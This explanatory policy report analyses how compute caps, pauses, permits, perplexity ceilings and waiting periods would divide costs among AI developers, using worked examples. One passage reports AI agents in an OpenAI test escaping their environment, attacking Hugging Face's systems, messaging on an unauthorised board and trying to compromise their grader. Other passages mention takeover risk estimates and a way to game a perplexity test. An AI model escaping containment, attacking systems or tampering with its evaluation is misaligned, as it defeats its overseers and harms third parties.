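# Sharing the Burdens of AI Compute Limits, Pauses and Licensing Fairly Among Developers

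## What AI training restrictions are and why their costs fall unevenly

AI training restrictions are rules that limit how far or how fast developers may advance the capabilities of their AI models. Governments can impose them by law, companices can agree on them together, or a single company can adopt them alone. In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for some form of restriction, and others in the industry asked who would bear the burden. Developers differ enormously in size, income and how close their models come to the best available, so the same rule may delay one company by a few weeks and deprive another of most of its prospects.

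### Compute as the point of control

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which computers adjust repeatedly until the model does well on its training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It equals the number of chips, times the useful operations each chip performs per second, times the seconds they run. For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) perform roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

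*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why regulators might govern AI through compute. Data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because people can copy them at almost no cost, whereas chips are physical objects. A large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect it. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips to a given buyer, and inspectors can count computing operations. A handful of firms dominate the key steps in making the chips, so governments have few companies to monitor. Compute is also expensive, so the developers who use the most of it are few and generally well known.

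The same paper lists weaknesses in this approach. Better algorithms and chips let a developer reach the same ability with less compute, and some small specialised models could be dangerous although they need little. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express objected that a data centre training a new model looks from outside exactly like one answering questions about recipes. The quantity of compute is therefore much easier to verify than its purpose, and any rule that depends on what the compute is for needs somebody inside the company to check.

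### Kinds of restriction

Six forms come up again and again, often in combination.

- A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer or model falls under a rule. It forbids nothing by itself. European and Californian law already contain thresholds of this kind.
- An absolute cap limits the amount of compute a developer may use for a purpose, and the amount is the same for every developer.
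- A share cap limits the fraction of its own compute that a developer may spend on making models more capable.
- A capability ceiling is a measured level of model ability that no developer may exceed until some condition holds, for instance that safeguards have passed a test.
- A pause is a halt to training more capable models, for a set time or until some condition holds.
- A licence is permission from an authority that a developer must hold before training or releasing certain models.

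Pacing is a looser term for deliberately slowing the growth of the most advanced capabilities without halting it, and several of these restrictions could do this. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026, gives worked examples. Its share cap would require each company to spend at least 70% of its compute on external inference, which means running existing models for outside customers, and at least 25% on safety research that it must publish. That leaves at most 5% for capability research, which covers the training, experiments and data generation meant to make models more capable. Its pause is the extreme case, in which all compute would go to outside customers.

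The 25% floor would be a large change. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that safety work took 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Safety work's share of the company's total compute would be lower, because research and development is only part of what a company uses compute for.

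### Kinds of developer

The industry calls the most capable current models the frontier. Leading developers have models at the frontier, and trailing developers are some months or more behind.

The leaders in the United States are mostly closed labs (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), which sell access to their models but keep the weights private. Anthropic had about 5,600 employees and the other two had more than 10,000 each, according to LinkedIn figures from July 2026 reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reported at the end of November that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that each American frontier lab is usually at most a few months ahead of the next, and that they usually lead Chinese models by no more than a year. By September, Anthropic had made a profit in two consecutive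 quarters, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). It has since agreed to pay the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate its safety, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*.

Well-funded challengers have the chips but a weaker hold on the market. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, raised $20 billion (Outlook India, *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*) in a single funding round. Investors put in that much because they expect the company to catch up, and they lose what they paid for if a rule prevents it.

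Open-weight labs, many of them Chinese, let anybody download their weights. Other companies can then run the same model and charge for it, so these labs earn less from each user than a closed lab would. Start-ups mostly rent their compute, and many build on others' models. Universities have far less compute than any of these and no product to sell, and governments already subsidise access to compute for researchers outside the big companies. State-backed labs differ because a government can cover their losses and may care more about national standing than about income.

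One merit of compute rules, according to the AI Futures Project, is that they would apply equally to all frontier companies, so a government could not use them to punish a company it disliked. This is a real protection, but the same rule can still cause much larger losses for some companies than for others.

In November 2026, Anthropic put off training its next model for six weeks, until January. Amodei called this delay "very substantial". For a lab with a three-month lead, six weeks is about half of that lead, while a university group years behind the frontier would hardly notice the delay. But Anthropic stopped alone. If every lab had stopped for the same six weeks, Anthropic would have kept its lead, which is why trailing firms object to a general freeze. Licensing places a greater burden on small developers relative to their size, because the paperwork costs roughly the same for an applicant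 with 20 employees as for one with 10,000.

### How pacing reached the agenda

Calls to stop training predate the present debate. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Musk signed it, but the labs carried on training. Amodei has since written that a slowdown made little sense at that time because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones.

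An accident in July 2026 changed opinion. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when about 1,200 AI agents, copies of a model that work through tasks on their own, escaped their closed test environment. According to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, hundreds of the agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI acknowledged that the models had been operating under reduced safeguards, which makes the episode a poorer guide to how its public products behave, but still a reason for concern about its internal testing.

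OpenAI then paused part of its training. Work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, stopped for a little more than two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in September, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. So a single company imposed the first notable pause of 2026 on itself, at its own expense, while its rivals were free to continue.

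On 28 July, days after the incident became public, employees of the leading labs released a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures when thezvi reprinted it the next day and 1,324 on 2 August, according to Willison (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development if that became necessary, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Their reason was that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs' problem in the same way.

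Support was uneven across companies. An early tally in thezvi's post has 546 signatures from Anthropic, or 9.8% of its staff, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. xAI was notably absent. These numbers can't safely be treated as a poll, because the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. Still, nearly half the signatures came from Anthropic, a leading developer, and critics of pacing have emphasised who stands to gain from it.

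Amodei turned the general request into a plan. His essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gives two reasons for acting. One is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he thinks has sped up progress drastically since the summer. The other is the Hugging Face incident; he fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm with greater abilities could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

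1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and a White House accord has since encouraged it across the industry.
2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help, because American antitrust law treats an agreement among competitors to restrict output with great suspicion.
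3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, China above all, as far as they can verify compliance.

This plan would slow AI development without halting it. Amodei wrote that coordination would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That gives a leading developer a reason to join, but a trailing developer may well read it as a description of what it would lose, because the advantage is over trailing developers.

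Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Outlook India correctly added that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan, and agreeing that somebody should slow down commits a lab to little until the plan includes specific numbers.

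Others refused outright, and *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) collected their objections. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that each lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train safely at its own pace. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, argued that market forces are already sufficient and no new laws are necessary.

At the end of November Amodei went further and outlined a law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarizes. The law would apply to frontier companies and exempt smaller ones. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. An agency could also block models that pass certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei prefers this to caps on compute, but he proposed no values for the thresholds.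 He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

### Worth, division and decision

People who argue about these plans often run together three questions that have different answers.

The first question is whether a restriction is worth having at all. That depends on how large the dangers are, what people would do with the extra time, and whether the restriction can work. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a 2026 essay, finds that the hard questions are feasibility and desirability, especially between countries. The second question is distributive fairness, or whether the rule divides its costs and benefits justly among those it affects. The third is procedural fairness, or whether those who make and apply the rule do so impartially and give a hearing to those who must live under it. Karpf was asking about procedure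 when he wondered whether the industry should police itself under the guidance of a man whose company was winning the race. Satya Nadella of Microsoft raised a procedural concern too. He supports pacing but does not want a handful of entities to control it.

People easily confuse whether to restrict AI training with how to divide the costs. The American Conservative, for example, objects that pacing would produce a cartel, because established companies can afford heavy regulation and new ones cannot. If that is true, it is a strong objection to how a particular plan divides the burden, but a legislator could meet it by exempting or compensating small firms while keeping the restriction. Amodei's November outline already partly does this, although a challenger just above its threshold would get no relief. The reverse mistake is as common. Someone convinced that the danger is grave may conclude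 that any division of the costs is acceptable, and then be surprised when those who lose out will not cooperate.

This report assumes that a government has decided to restrict training, and asks whether it divides the burdens fairly and whether it decides fairly. The first step is to measure the losses, since nobody can judge how a rule divides them without knowing who loses what. The designer must then decide which developers the rule covers, because a slightly higher or lower threshold can exempt a developer entirely. The next steps are to choose a principle that could justify the remaining inequalities to the developers who bear them, and to compensate for losses that the principle does not justify. The same problems arise between countries, which have no common authority to settle them. The last step is to check whether each party would do at least as well by joining as by staying out,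 and by obeying as by cheating, and whether those who lose would accept that the authority had any right to ask them to bear those losses.

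## Working out who loses under each form of limit

### The costs to count

A developer that does less capability research ends the year with a weaker model than it otherwise would, and will probably sell less. Anthropic warned investors about this in the prospectus it filed in October 2026. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post from December, Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. The post also quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back the model Mythos from February to June.

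Losing compute reduces progress less than one might expect, though. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) explains that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute than the last. If, as a rough approximation, every doubling of research compute yields one equal step, a lab that drops from 600 units of compute to 150 loses two steps, and so does a lab that drops from 60 to 15. The fraction of compute a developer loses is therefore a better measure of the damage than the number of chips it loses.

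Chips that a developer may no longer use for training still cost money. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that suppliers of compute now insist on multi-year contracts with larger down payments, and that the hourly price of an Nvidia H100 chip on a one-year contract has risen 60% in a year. A company with customers waiting can use the spare chips to serve them, and may even gain from the change while compute is this scarce. A company without customers has to leave the chips idle or sublet them. A regulator has good reason to restrict subletting, because the new tenant might use the chips for capability research.

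A limit can also freeze a developer's rank in the market. This suits the leader but seriously hurts a company whose whole plan is to catch up, and the investors who funded it. Start-ups are especially exposed because their funding often depends on a timetable. Arcee, which makes open-source models, had secured money and compute from a single partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data centre was late. A rule that postpones a start-up's next model could similarly undo its financing. Leaders seem less vulnerable. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced its six-week delay, but this is weak evidence of investors' view of the delay because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

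Finally, enforcing a limit exposes secrets, because whoever checks that a developer complies sees how it trains its models. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators the same access as an employee, but thezvi reports that neither has quite delivered it, since both have intellectual property to protect and full access turned out to be expensive. This burden falls mainly on leading developers, who have the most worth copying, and if their methods leak, trailing developers gain much of what the leaders lose.

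### The choice of baseline

Whether a developer loses under a limit depends on what its position is compared with. Suppose a lab is six months behind the leader and expects to be only three months behind in a year, but a pause holds everyone in place for that year. The lab has lost nothing compared with its position today, because the gap is still six months. It has, however, lost the three months of catching up it expected, while the leader has kept a lead that would otherwise have halved.

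One can also compare the rule with a race that may end in disaster. For the sake of example, the AI Futures Project supposed that going at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Strict limits on risk might lower that chance to about 40%. A trailing company that would be worth 100 without a takeover and nothing with one has an expected value of 25 in the race. Under the limits, it has a 60% chance of avoiding a takeover, so it would break even if the rule cut its value without a takeover from 100 to about 42, a loss of more than half.

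These figures are very high, and the Project is highly uncertain about them. If the risk were 5% in a race and 3% under the limits, the company would break even only if it kept 98 of its 100. So two people who agree on how a rule affects a company's business can still disagree about whether the company loses, because they disagree about the danger.

The comparison with disaster helps show whether a company has any reason to accept a limit, but it is a poor guide to fairness. On the Project's figures, a rule could transfer half of every trailing company's business to the leader and still leave them all better off than the race would. The expected position is the best baseline for measuring how a rule divides losses, but nobody can observe it, and every trailing firm has an interest in claiming that it was about to catch up. A regulator could reasonably start from how fast the firm has closed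 the gap over the past year or two, and ask for evidence before assuming anything faster.

### Four invented developers

The four developers in this table are invented, and their figures are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. One unit is a fixed amount of compute per year.

| Developer | Total compute | Capability research | Research as a share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
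| Challenger | 400 | 300 | 75% |
| Open-weight lab | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Academic consortium | 10 | 10 | 100% |

The leader spends the smallest share of its compute on research, a realistic 60%, because it has the most customers to serve. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative company that spends 64% of its compute on capability research and 19% on serving customers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) gives an older estimate that inference took 44% of OpenAI's compute, which would leave at most 56% for all research. The open-weight lab has few customers of its own because other companies can host its models, and the consortium has none.

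The calculations below apply each rule to all four developers. Most real proposals cover only frontier companies, so the consortium's figures mainly show how much it would gain from an exemption.

### Share caps

A share cap of 15% leaves the leader 150 units of capability research, the challenger 60, the open-weight lab 15 and the consortium 1.5. Although the same percentage applies to every developer, the leader's advantage over the open-weight lab grows from 6.7 times to 10 times, and its advantage over the challenger grows from 2 times to 2.5 times.

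This happens because a share cap makes research compute proportional to total compute. The leader already used 40% of its compute for other things, so the cap cuts its research compute by 75%, compared with 80% for the challenger, 83% for the open-weight lab and 85% for the consortium. Measured in doublings of compute, the leader loses 2 and the open-weight lab loses about 2.6. The difference of a little over half a doubling is a real handicap for the open-weight lab, but a much smaller one than it looks from the change from 6.7 to 10.

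The effect on income may well matter more. The cap frees 450 of the leader's units, more than the challenger's entire stock, and the leader can use them to serve paying customers. The open-weight lab gets back 75 units but must compete for customers with every other company that hosts its models. The consortium gets back 8.5 and has nothing to sell. The leader's extra supply would also push down the price of using AI, which helps start-ups that build on other companies' models and hurts the open-weight lab further.

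A 15% share cap also means that a developer has to acquire 6.7 units of compute to gain one unit of capability research, and find another use for the other 5.7. A company with a long queue of customers can do this at a profit. The consortium would need 67 units in total to do the research it now does with 10.

### Absolute caps and tradable permits

An absolute cap of 100 units of capability research leaves the leader and the challenger with 100 units each, the open-weight lab with 90 and the consortium with 10. The leader loses 83% of its research and the challenger 67%, while the other two lose nothing. From then on, the open-weight lab can do almost as much research each year as the leader. The leader keeps its existing models, data and customers, so the cap gives trailing developers a chance to catch up but doesn't make them equal to the leader.

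The share cap is stricter than the absolute cap. Without a cap, the four developers use 1,000 units of capability research between them. The share cap cuts this to 226.5 and the absolute cap to 300. An absolute cap of about 72 would match the share cap's total, but it would also cut the open-weight lab's research by a fifth. So an absolute cap spares trailing developers only while it stays above what they use, and a government that keeps lowering it will eventually restrict them too.

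Capping the size of single training runs would achieve much less than capping total research compute, although inspectors can spot large runs more easily. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026), felipecalerof estimates that final training runs use only about 10% of research compute. On that estimate, the leader's biggest run takes 60 units and the challenger's takes 30. A limit of 30 units per run would halve the leader's biggest run and affect nobody else, but the leader could still spend 570 units on experiments and smaller runs. felipecalerof would therefore cap total research compute, add a tax that rises with research compute below the cap, and keep a limit on single runs only as a backstop. The tax would fall mostly on big users, although it would hurt a challenger with little income more than a leader with the same bill and plenty of cash.

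A government could instead issue permits for a fixed total of capability research and let developers trade them, as some countries do with carbon emissions. If it issues 250 permits and grandfathers them, meaning it hands them out in proportion to past research, the leader gets 150, the challenger 75, the open-weight lab 22.5 and the consortium 2.5. Everyone loses 75%, so each developer keeps the same proportional advantage over the next. If the government divides the 250 equally, each developer gets 62.5. The consortium can use only 10 of these, so it has 52.5 to sell.

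If permits trade freely, developers that expect to earn most from research will buy from those that expect to earn less, whatever the starting shares. The starting shares then mostly determine who pays whom. Grandfathering gives the leader 150 permits free. Under equal shares, it would have to buy 87.5 to reach that number, taking everything the consortium can spare and 35 more from the challenger or the open-weight lab. The open-weight lab's own 62.5 permits would be 31% less than it now uses, and it would have to outbid the leader to make up the difference. A rich company might also buy permits just to keep them from its rivals, so a regulator would probably want to limit how many any company can hold.

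Trading can also move compute to more dangerous uses. A ton of carbon does the same harm wherever it is emitted, but as felipecalerof argues, a unit of compute in a frontier lab is not interchangeable with one in a start-up. When the consortium sells 52.5 permits to the leader, total research stays within the limit, but capacity that would have gone to harmless academic work goes to research on the most dangerous models. Equal permits are therefore a good way to get money to small developers but a rather poor way to slow frontier development. A government that wanted both could forbid sales to developers above some level of capability, but the consortium would then have fewer buyers and get a lower price.

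### A full pause and the AI Futures proposals

The AI Futures Project starts with the options that are easiest to enforce. It sees its full pause as a stopgap until training can resume under better rules. Companies would have to idle any compute they can't use to serve outside customers.

All four example developers would then do no capability research. The leader would need customers for 600 more units of compute. The consortium has no customers, so all its compute would stand idle. The Project acknowledges that companies could still generate training data in advance and store it, and that their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. Both would favour developers with a lot of compute and staff. A leader may also have finished models that it hasn't released. A ban on improving models would not by itself stop it from releasing them, so it could move further ahead in the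 market during the pause.

For longer use, the Project suggests combining a 70% minimum for outside customers with a 25% minimum for published safety research. In the example, this leaves 50 units of capability research for the leader, 20 for the challenger, 5 for the open-weight lab and 0.5 for the consortium. The ratios between them are the same as under the 15% cap, but the customer minimum is harder on small developers because they would have to expand their customer work by a larger factor. If all compute not used for capability research currently serves customers, the leader would have to expand customer work from 400 units to 700, which is less than double, the challenger from 100 to 280, and the open-weight lab from 10 to 70, which is seven times as much. If the lab could find no more customers and the rule counted only chips in use, its 10 units of customer work would allow it to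 run only 14 units in total, of which 0.7 could go to capability research.

The safety minimum partly offsets this. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the Project would have companies publish the results and nearly all the code, except things like code that reveals a model's architecture. A company that used this compute to make its models more capable would pay for all of the work while its competitors shared the benefit. The minimum would start at around 5% and rise once the arrangement worked. Companies could also donate the compute to AI safety non-profits.

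Some of the published work would still make models more capable. The Project assumes it would do so by as much as a further 5% of a company's compute would. For the leader, that is 50 units' worth of research, ten times what the open-weight lab could do itself, and the lab could read most of it for free. The consortium already publishes its work, so it would give up no secrets, and it might receive donated compute.

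Two side conditions also matter to trailing developers. Companies would agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside, which would hurt developers that learn from the output of stronger models, and not to train on their customers' data, which would hurt developers with many customers.

In November Larsen and Dean, writing for the same organisation, proposed a simpler scheme that combines a 15% cap on capability research with audited disclosure. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs into capability research and other work, and publish the share of each, which an independent auditor would check. Anything that makes models more capable would count as capability research even if it also makes them safer, as would internal use of AI to support such research. They estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid AI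 improvement driven by AI itself, by about a year. They think this delay alone is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover.

On the slider for the illustrative company, a setting slightly looser than the cap reduces capability research from 64% to 19% of compute and raises serving customers from 19% to 51%. The company would need customers for 2.7 times as much compute as before. A famous company could very likely find them in the present shortage, but a less established one might not.

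Checking is imperfect. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that each company make a disclosure every two weeks and describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it says are not capability research. They argue that, with further measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of total compute, the leader could hide 60 units, which is four times the open-weight lab's whole allowance. The same percentage error would let the lab hide only 6 units.

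Both share schemes give the leader an advantage when they end. If a 15% cap lapsed, the leader could immediately move 450 units back into capability research, while the open-weight lab could move only 75. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call this build-up of unused potential an overhang, and they concede that almost every method of slowing AI produces one.

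The AI Futures Project likes a limit on risk itself best in principle, but thinks it would be the hardest option to run. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work causes an existential catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a maximum, such as 1% a month. This would bind the company doing the riskiest work, whatever its size. A leader with strong safeguards could continue while a careless challenger had to stop, so the rule would not consistently favor either leaders or challengers. Companies would have to show outsiders a great deal, and their permission to continue would depend on judgments that are hard to prove wrong or biased.

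The Institute for Progress, a think tank, favors deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous and acting only once a company passes a threshold. Companies would then have incentives to move resources from the dangerous research into safety or into spreading existing AI more widely. Leading developers would normally reach such thresholds first. Trailing developers could continue as before and would know roughly where the limit was before they reached it.

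### A ceiling on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a capability ceiling that does not depend on how a company uses its compute. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, for example with a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

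Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen in training. The model reads a passage and, before each token (a word or part of a word), assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the passage, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

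GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's test, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. From GPT-3.5 to the recent model, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% to 47%. Pachocki reported that the 0.76 model began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities somewhere between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know which. He did not set a value for the limit.

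Suppose developers agreed on a limit of 0.70. OpenAI's model, at 0.76, would be 0.06 away. Microsoft has reported 0.819 for MAI-2 Base on the same test, according to thezvi, which is 0.119 away, so Microsoft could lower its score about twice as much before it had to stop. This is nearly the opposite of a pause, because the limit would stop the leader first and let the other developers catch up.

Trailing developers may not gain so much in practice, because perplexity captures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Later training can make a model far more capable without changing its perplexity. thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although the later model was much more capable. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough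 for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. A leader at the ceiling could therefore still extend its lead, especially if it had plenty of compute.

The leader could also keep discovering better pretraining methods and save them for later. Trailing developers would get these methods with little effort if they leaked, but if they stayed secret, the leader could jump ahead as soon as the limit was lifted. Larsen and colleagues would prefer a version that also restricts this stockpiling. Without such a restriction, the ceiling may narrow the gap only while it is in force.

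Someone would also have to judge the measurements, and Pachocki did not say who. Larsen and colleagues point out that a developer could train a capable model never to use the letter Z, which would make its perplexity infinite and make it appear far from the limit. Auditors would catch that trick easily, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary design choices. Direct comparisons are also difficult because labs split text into tokens differently and train on different data. Microsoft could compare itself directly with OpenAI only because it uses the same tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test, which consists of OpenAI's internal code. An open-weight lab in another country is unlikely to get that permission, so a fair ceiling would need a test that belongs to no competitor. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could build one fairly easily.

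Disclosure also has drawbacks for labs. They normally treat these scores as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (2026), and Pachocki acknowledged that publication gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress. Anthropic may also face a legal difficulty. It is under post-offering restrictions until 14 December, and thezvi suspects that if it published a score now, investors could ask why the prospectus had left it out.

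### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days for frontier companies would limit a particular use of new models, not the amount of compute. The responsible agency could extend the wait, according to Mynavi News. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself, during which it may still use a new model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally.

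If a leader finishes such a model every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days takes up between a third and a half of each cycle, while Anthropic's 14 days take up about 8%. The leader can keep using its previous model during the wait, so it loses only the extra help the new model would have given. That loss could still be large. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

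A developer whose best model is well behind the frontier would not have to wait, and might even gain an advantage. If the leader put its new model on sale immediately, an exempt rival could pay to use it for capability research while the leader was still waiting. Legislators would have to decide whether to extend the wait to customers. If they did not, the leader would have a reason to delay the sale.

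The AI Futures Project has a much stricter version, in which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Its effect on rank depends on whose models a company may use. Suppose a challenger is six months behind. If each company uses only its own old models, the leader still does research with a model six months ahead of the challenger's. If the challenger can rent the leader's nine-month-old model, both have equally good models for research. The public would also get new models before the developers' own researchers could use them, so the leader would lose the advantage of having better tools in-house than anyone can buy.

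Anthropic has delayed the training run for its next model but is continuing smaller-scale research. Amodei expects this research to recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it, according to Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* (2026). Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff from training and inference teams to safety and other work, and is moving more than 100 others.

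A company that voluntarily restrains itself bears the burden alone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was holding back its largest training run while Meta was speeding up. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), Fist, Khan and colleagues say that policy should avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious labs. A common waiting period does this better than a voluntary one. They also want to avoid concentrating power in a small set of companies, and a wait that binds only frontier developers does that better than a share cap that binds everyone.

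### What trailing firms object to

In September 2026 NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* reported objections from companies behind the frontier. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, an open-source AI developer backed by the United Arab Emirates, said the institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. In an industry-wide freeze, he said, "whoever has the strongest model today is going to dominate the market share". Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian start-up Cohere, said that a blanket slowdown coordinated in private would lock in the advantage of the few labs with the most compute, capital and distribution. The AI company Perplexity urged scepticism towards any company that asks for regulation that protects its own position.

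Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, said that smaller firms that can't compete on product or quality might then be locked out. They would have to sell themselves to an established company or close.

These objections are strong against a universal pause. Bellamy's six-month gap would still be six months when the pause ended, and in the meantime the leaders could use their lead to sign up customers and raise money. A trailing firm has less income while it waits. The damage depends on how long the pause lasts. A six-week pause would probably ruin very few companies, but an open-ended one would frighten a trailing firm's investors from the first day, because nobody could tell them when the firm might start to catch up again.

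The same objections are much weaker against a ceiling that only the leaders have reached. At its present pace, Bellamy's institute would reach the ceiling in six months. If the ceiling then stood for another six months, the institute could spend that time competing using models as good as anybody's. Catching up might take longer, since trailing labs learn a lot from the leaders' models and methods, and may slow down when the leaders do. On the other hand, better chips and algorithms keep making a fixed level of ability cheaper to reach, as felipecalerof notes, so more developers could get there over time.

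A ceiling could make companies' models equally good, but it would not remove the leader's advantages in capital and distribution, both of which Frosst listed. The leader would still have a bigger sales force and more chips to serve customers, and these might matter more once companies no longer differed in quality. Bedoya feared that some firms would have no way to compete on quality. A ceiling would mostly remove that problem, but smaller firms could still lose on price.

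An absolute cap of 100 units would give the open-weight lab no reason to complain. The challenger would have a mixed case, because it would lose two thirds of its research but could do as much each year as the leader. Bellamy or Frosst would also find it hard to object on these grounds to waiting periods for frontier companies.

The objections still have some force against share caps, even though these allow everyone to do research. Trailing developers may keep training, so there is no freeze, but they lose a larger fraction of their research than the leader does and have fewer customers for the compute that the cap frees. A trailing firm would make a better case by citing those figures than by talking about a freeze. It could also ask for an exemption, or for an absolute allowance below which the percentage does not apply. With an allowance of 50 units, for example, the open-weight lab would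 keep 50 instead of 15 and the consortium would keep all 10, while the total for the four developers would rise only from 226.5 to 270.

Perplexity's warning is a good reason to check how a leading firm's proposal would affect its rivals, but it doesn't settle what the effect would be. Amodei has rejected a full pause, and his own company would be among the first bound by the wait he favours. Trailing firms also have commercial interests in the outcome. Part of Frosst's complaint was about private coordination, and a government could address that part by setting the same limits itself.

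The table below applies each form of limit to all four developers without exemptions, unless a rule by its nature covers only the frontier. Figures for capability research are in the order leader, challenger, open-weight lab and consortium.

| Form of limit | Capability research left | Whom it binds first or hardest | Effect on rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 600 / 300 / 90 / 10 | Nobody | Open to competition |
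| Full pause | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | Everyone at once; hardest on those without customers | Preserves it |
| Minimum shares (70% customers, 25% safety) | 50 / 20 / 5 / 0.5 | Developers with few customers | Widens the gap in research; published safety work narrows it somewhat |
| 15% share cap | 150 / 60 / 15 / 1.5 | Developers that spend most of their compute on research | Widens the gap |
| Absolute cap of 100 | 100 / 100 / 90 / 10 | Leader, then challenger | Lets trailing developers catch up |
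| 250 permits, grandfathered | 150 / 75 / 22.5 / 2.5 before trading | Everyone in the same proportion | Preserves it |
| 250 permits, equal | 62.5 each before trading; the consortium can use 10 | Leader, then challenger | Lets trailing developers catch up, unless the leader buys up permits |
| Risk limit | Depends on the assessors | Whoever does the riskiest work | Could go either way |
| Perplexity limit | No limit on compute | Leader | Lets trailing developers reach the limit; later training may keep the leader ahead |
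| Wait of 60 to 90 days | No limit on compute | Companies at or near the frontier | Helps trailing developers a little |
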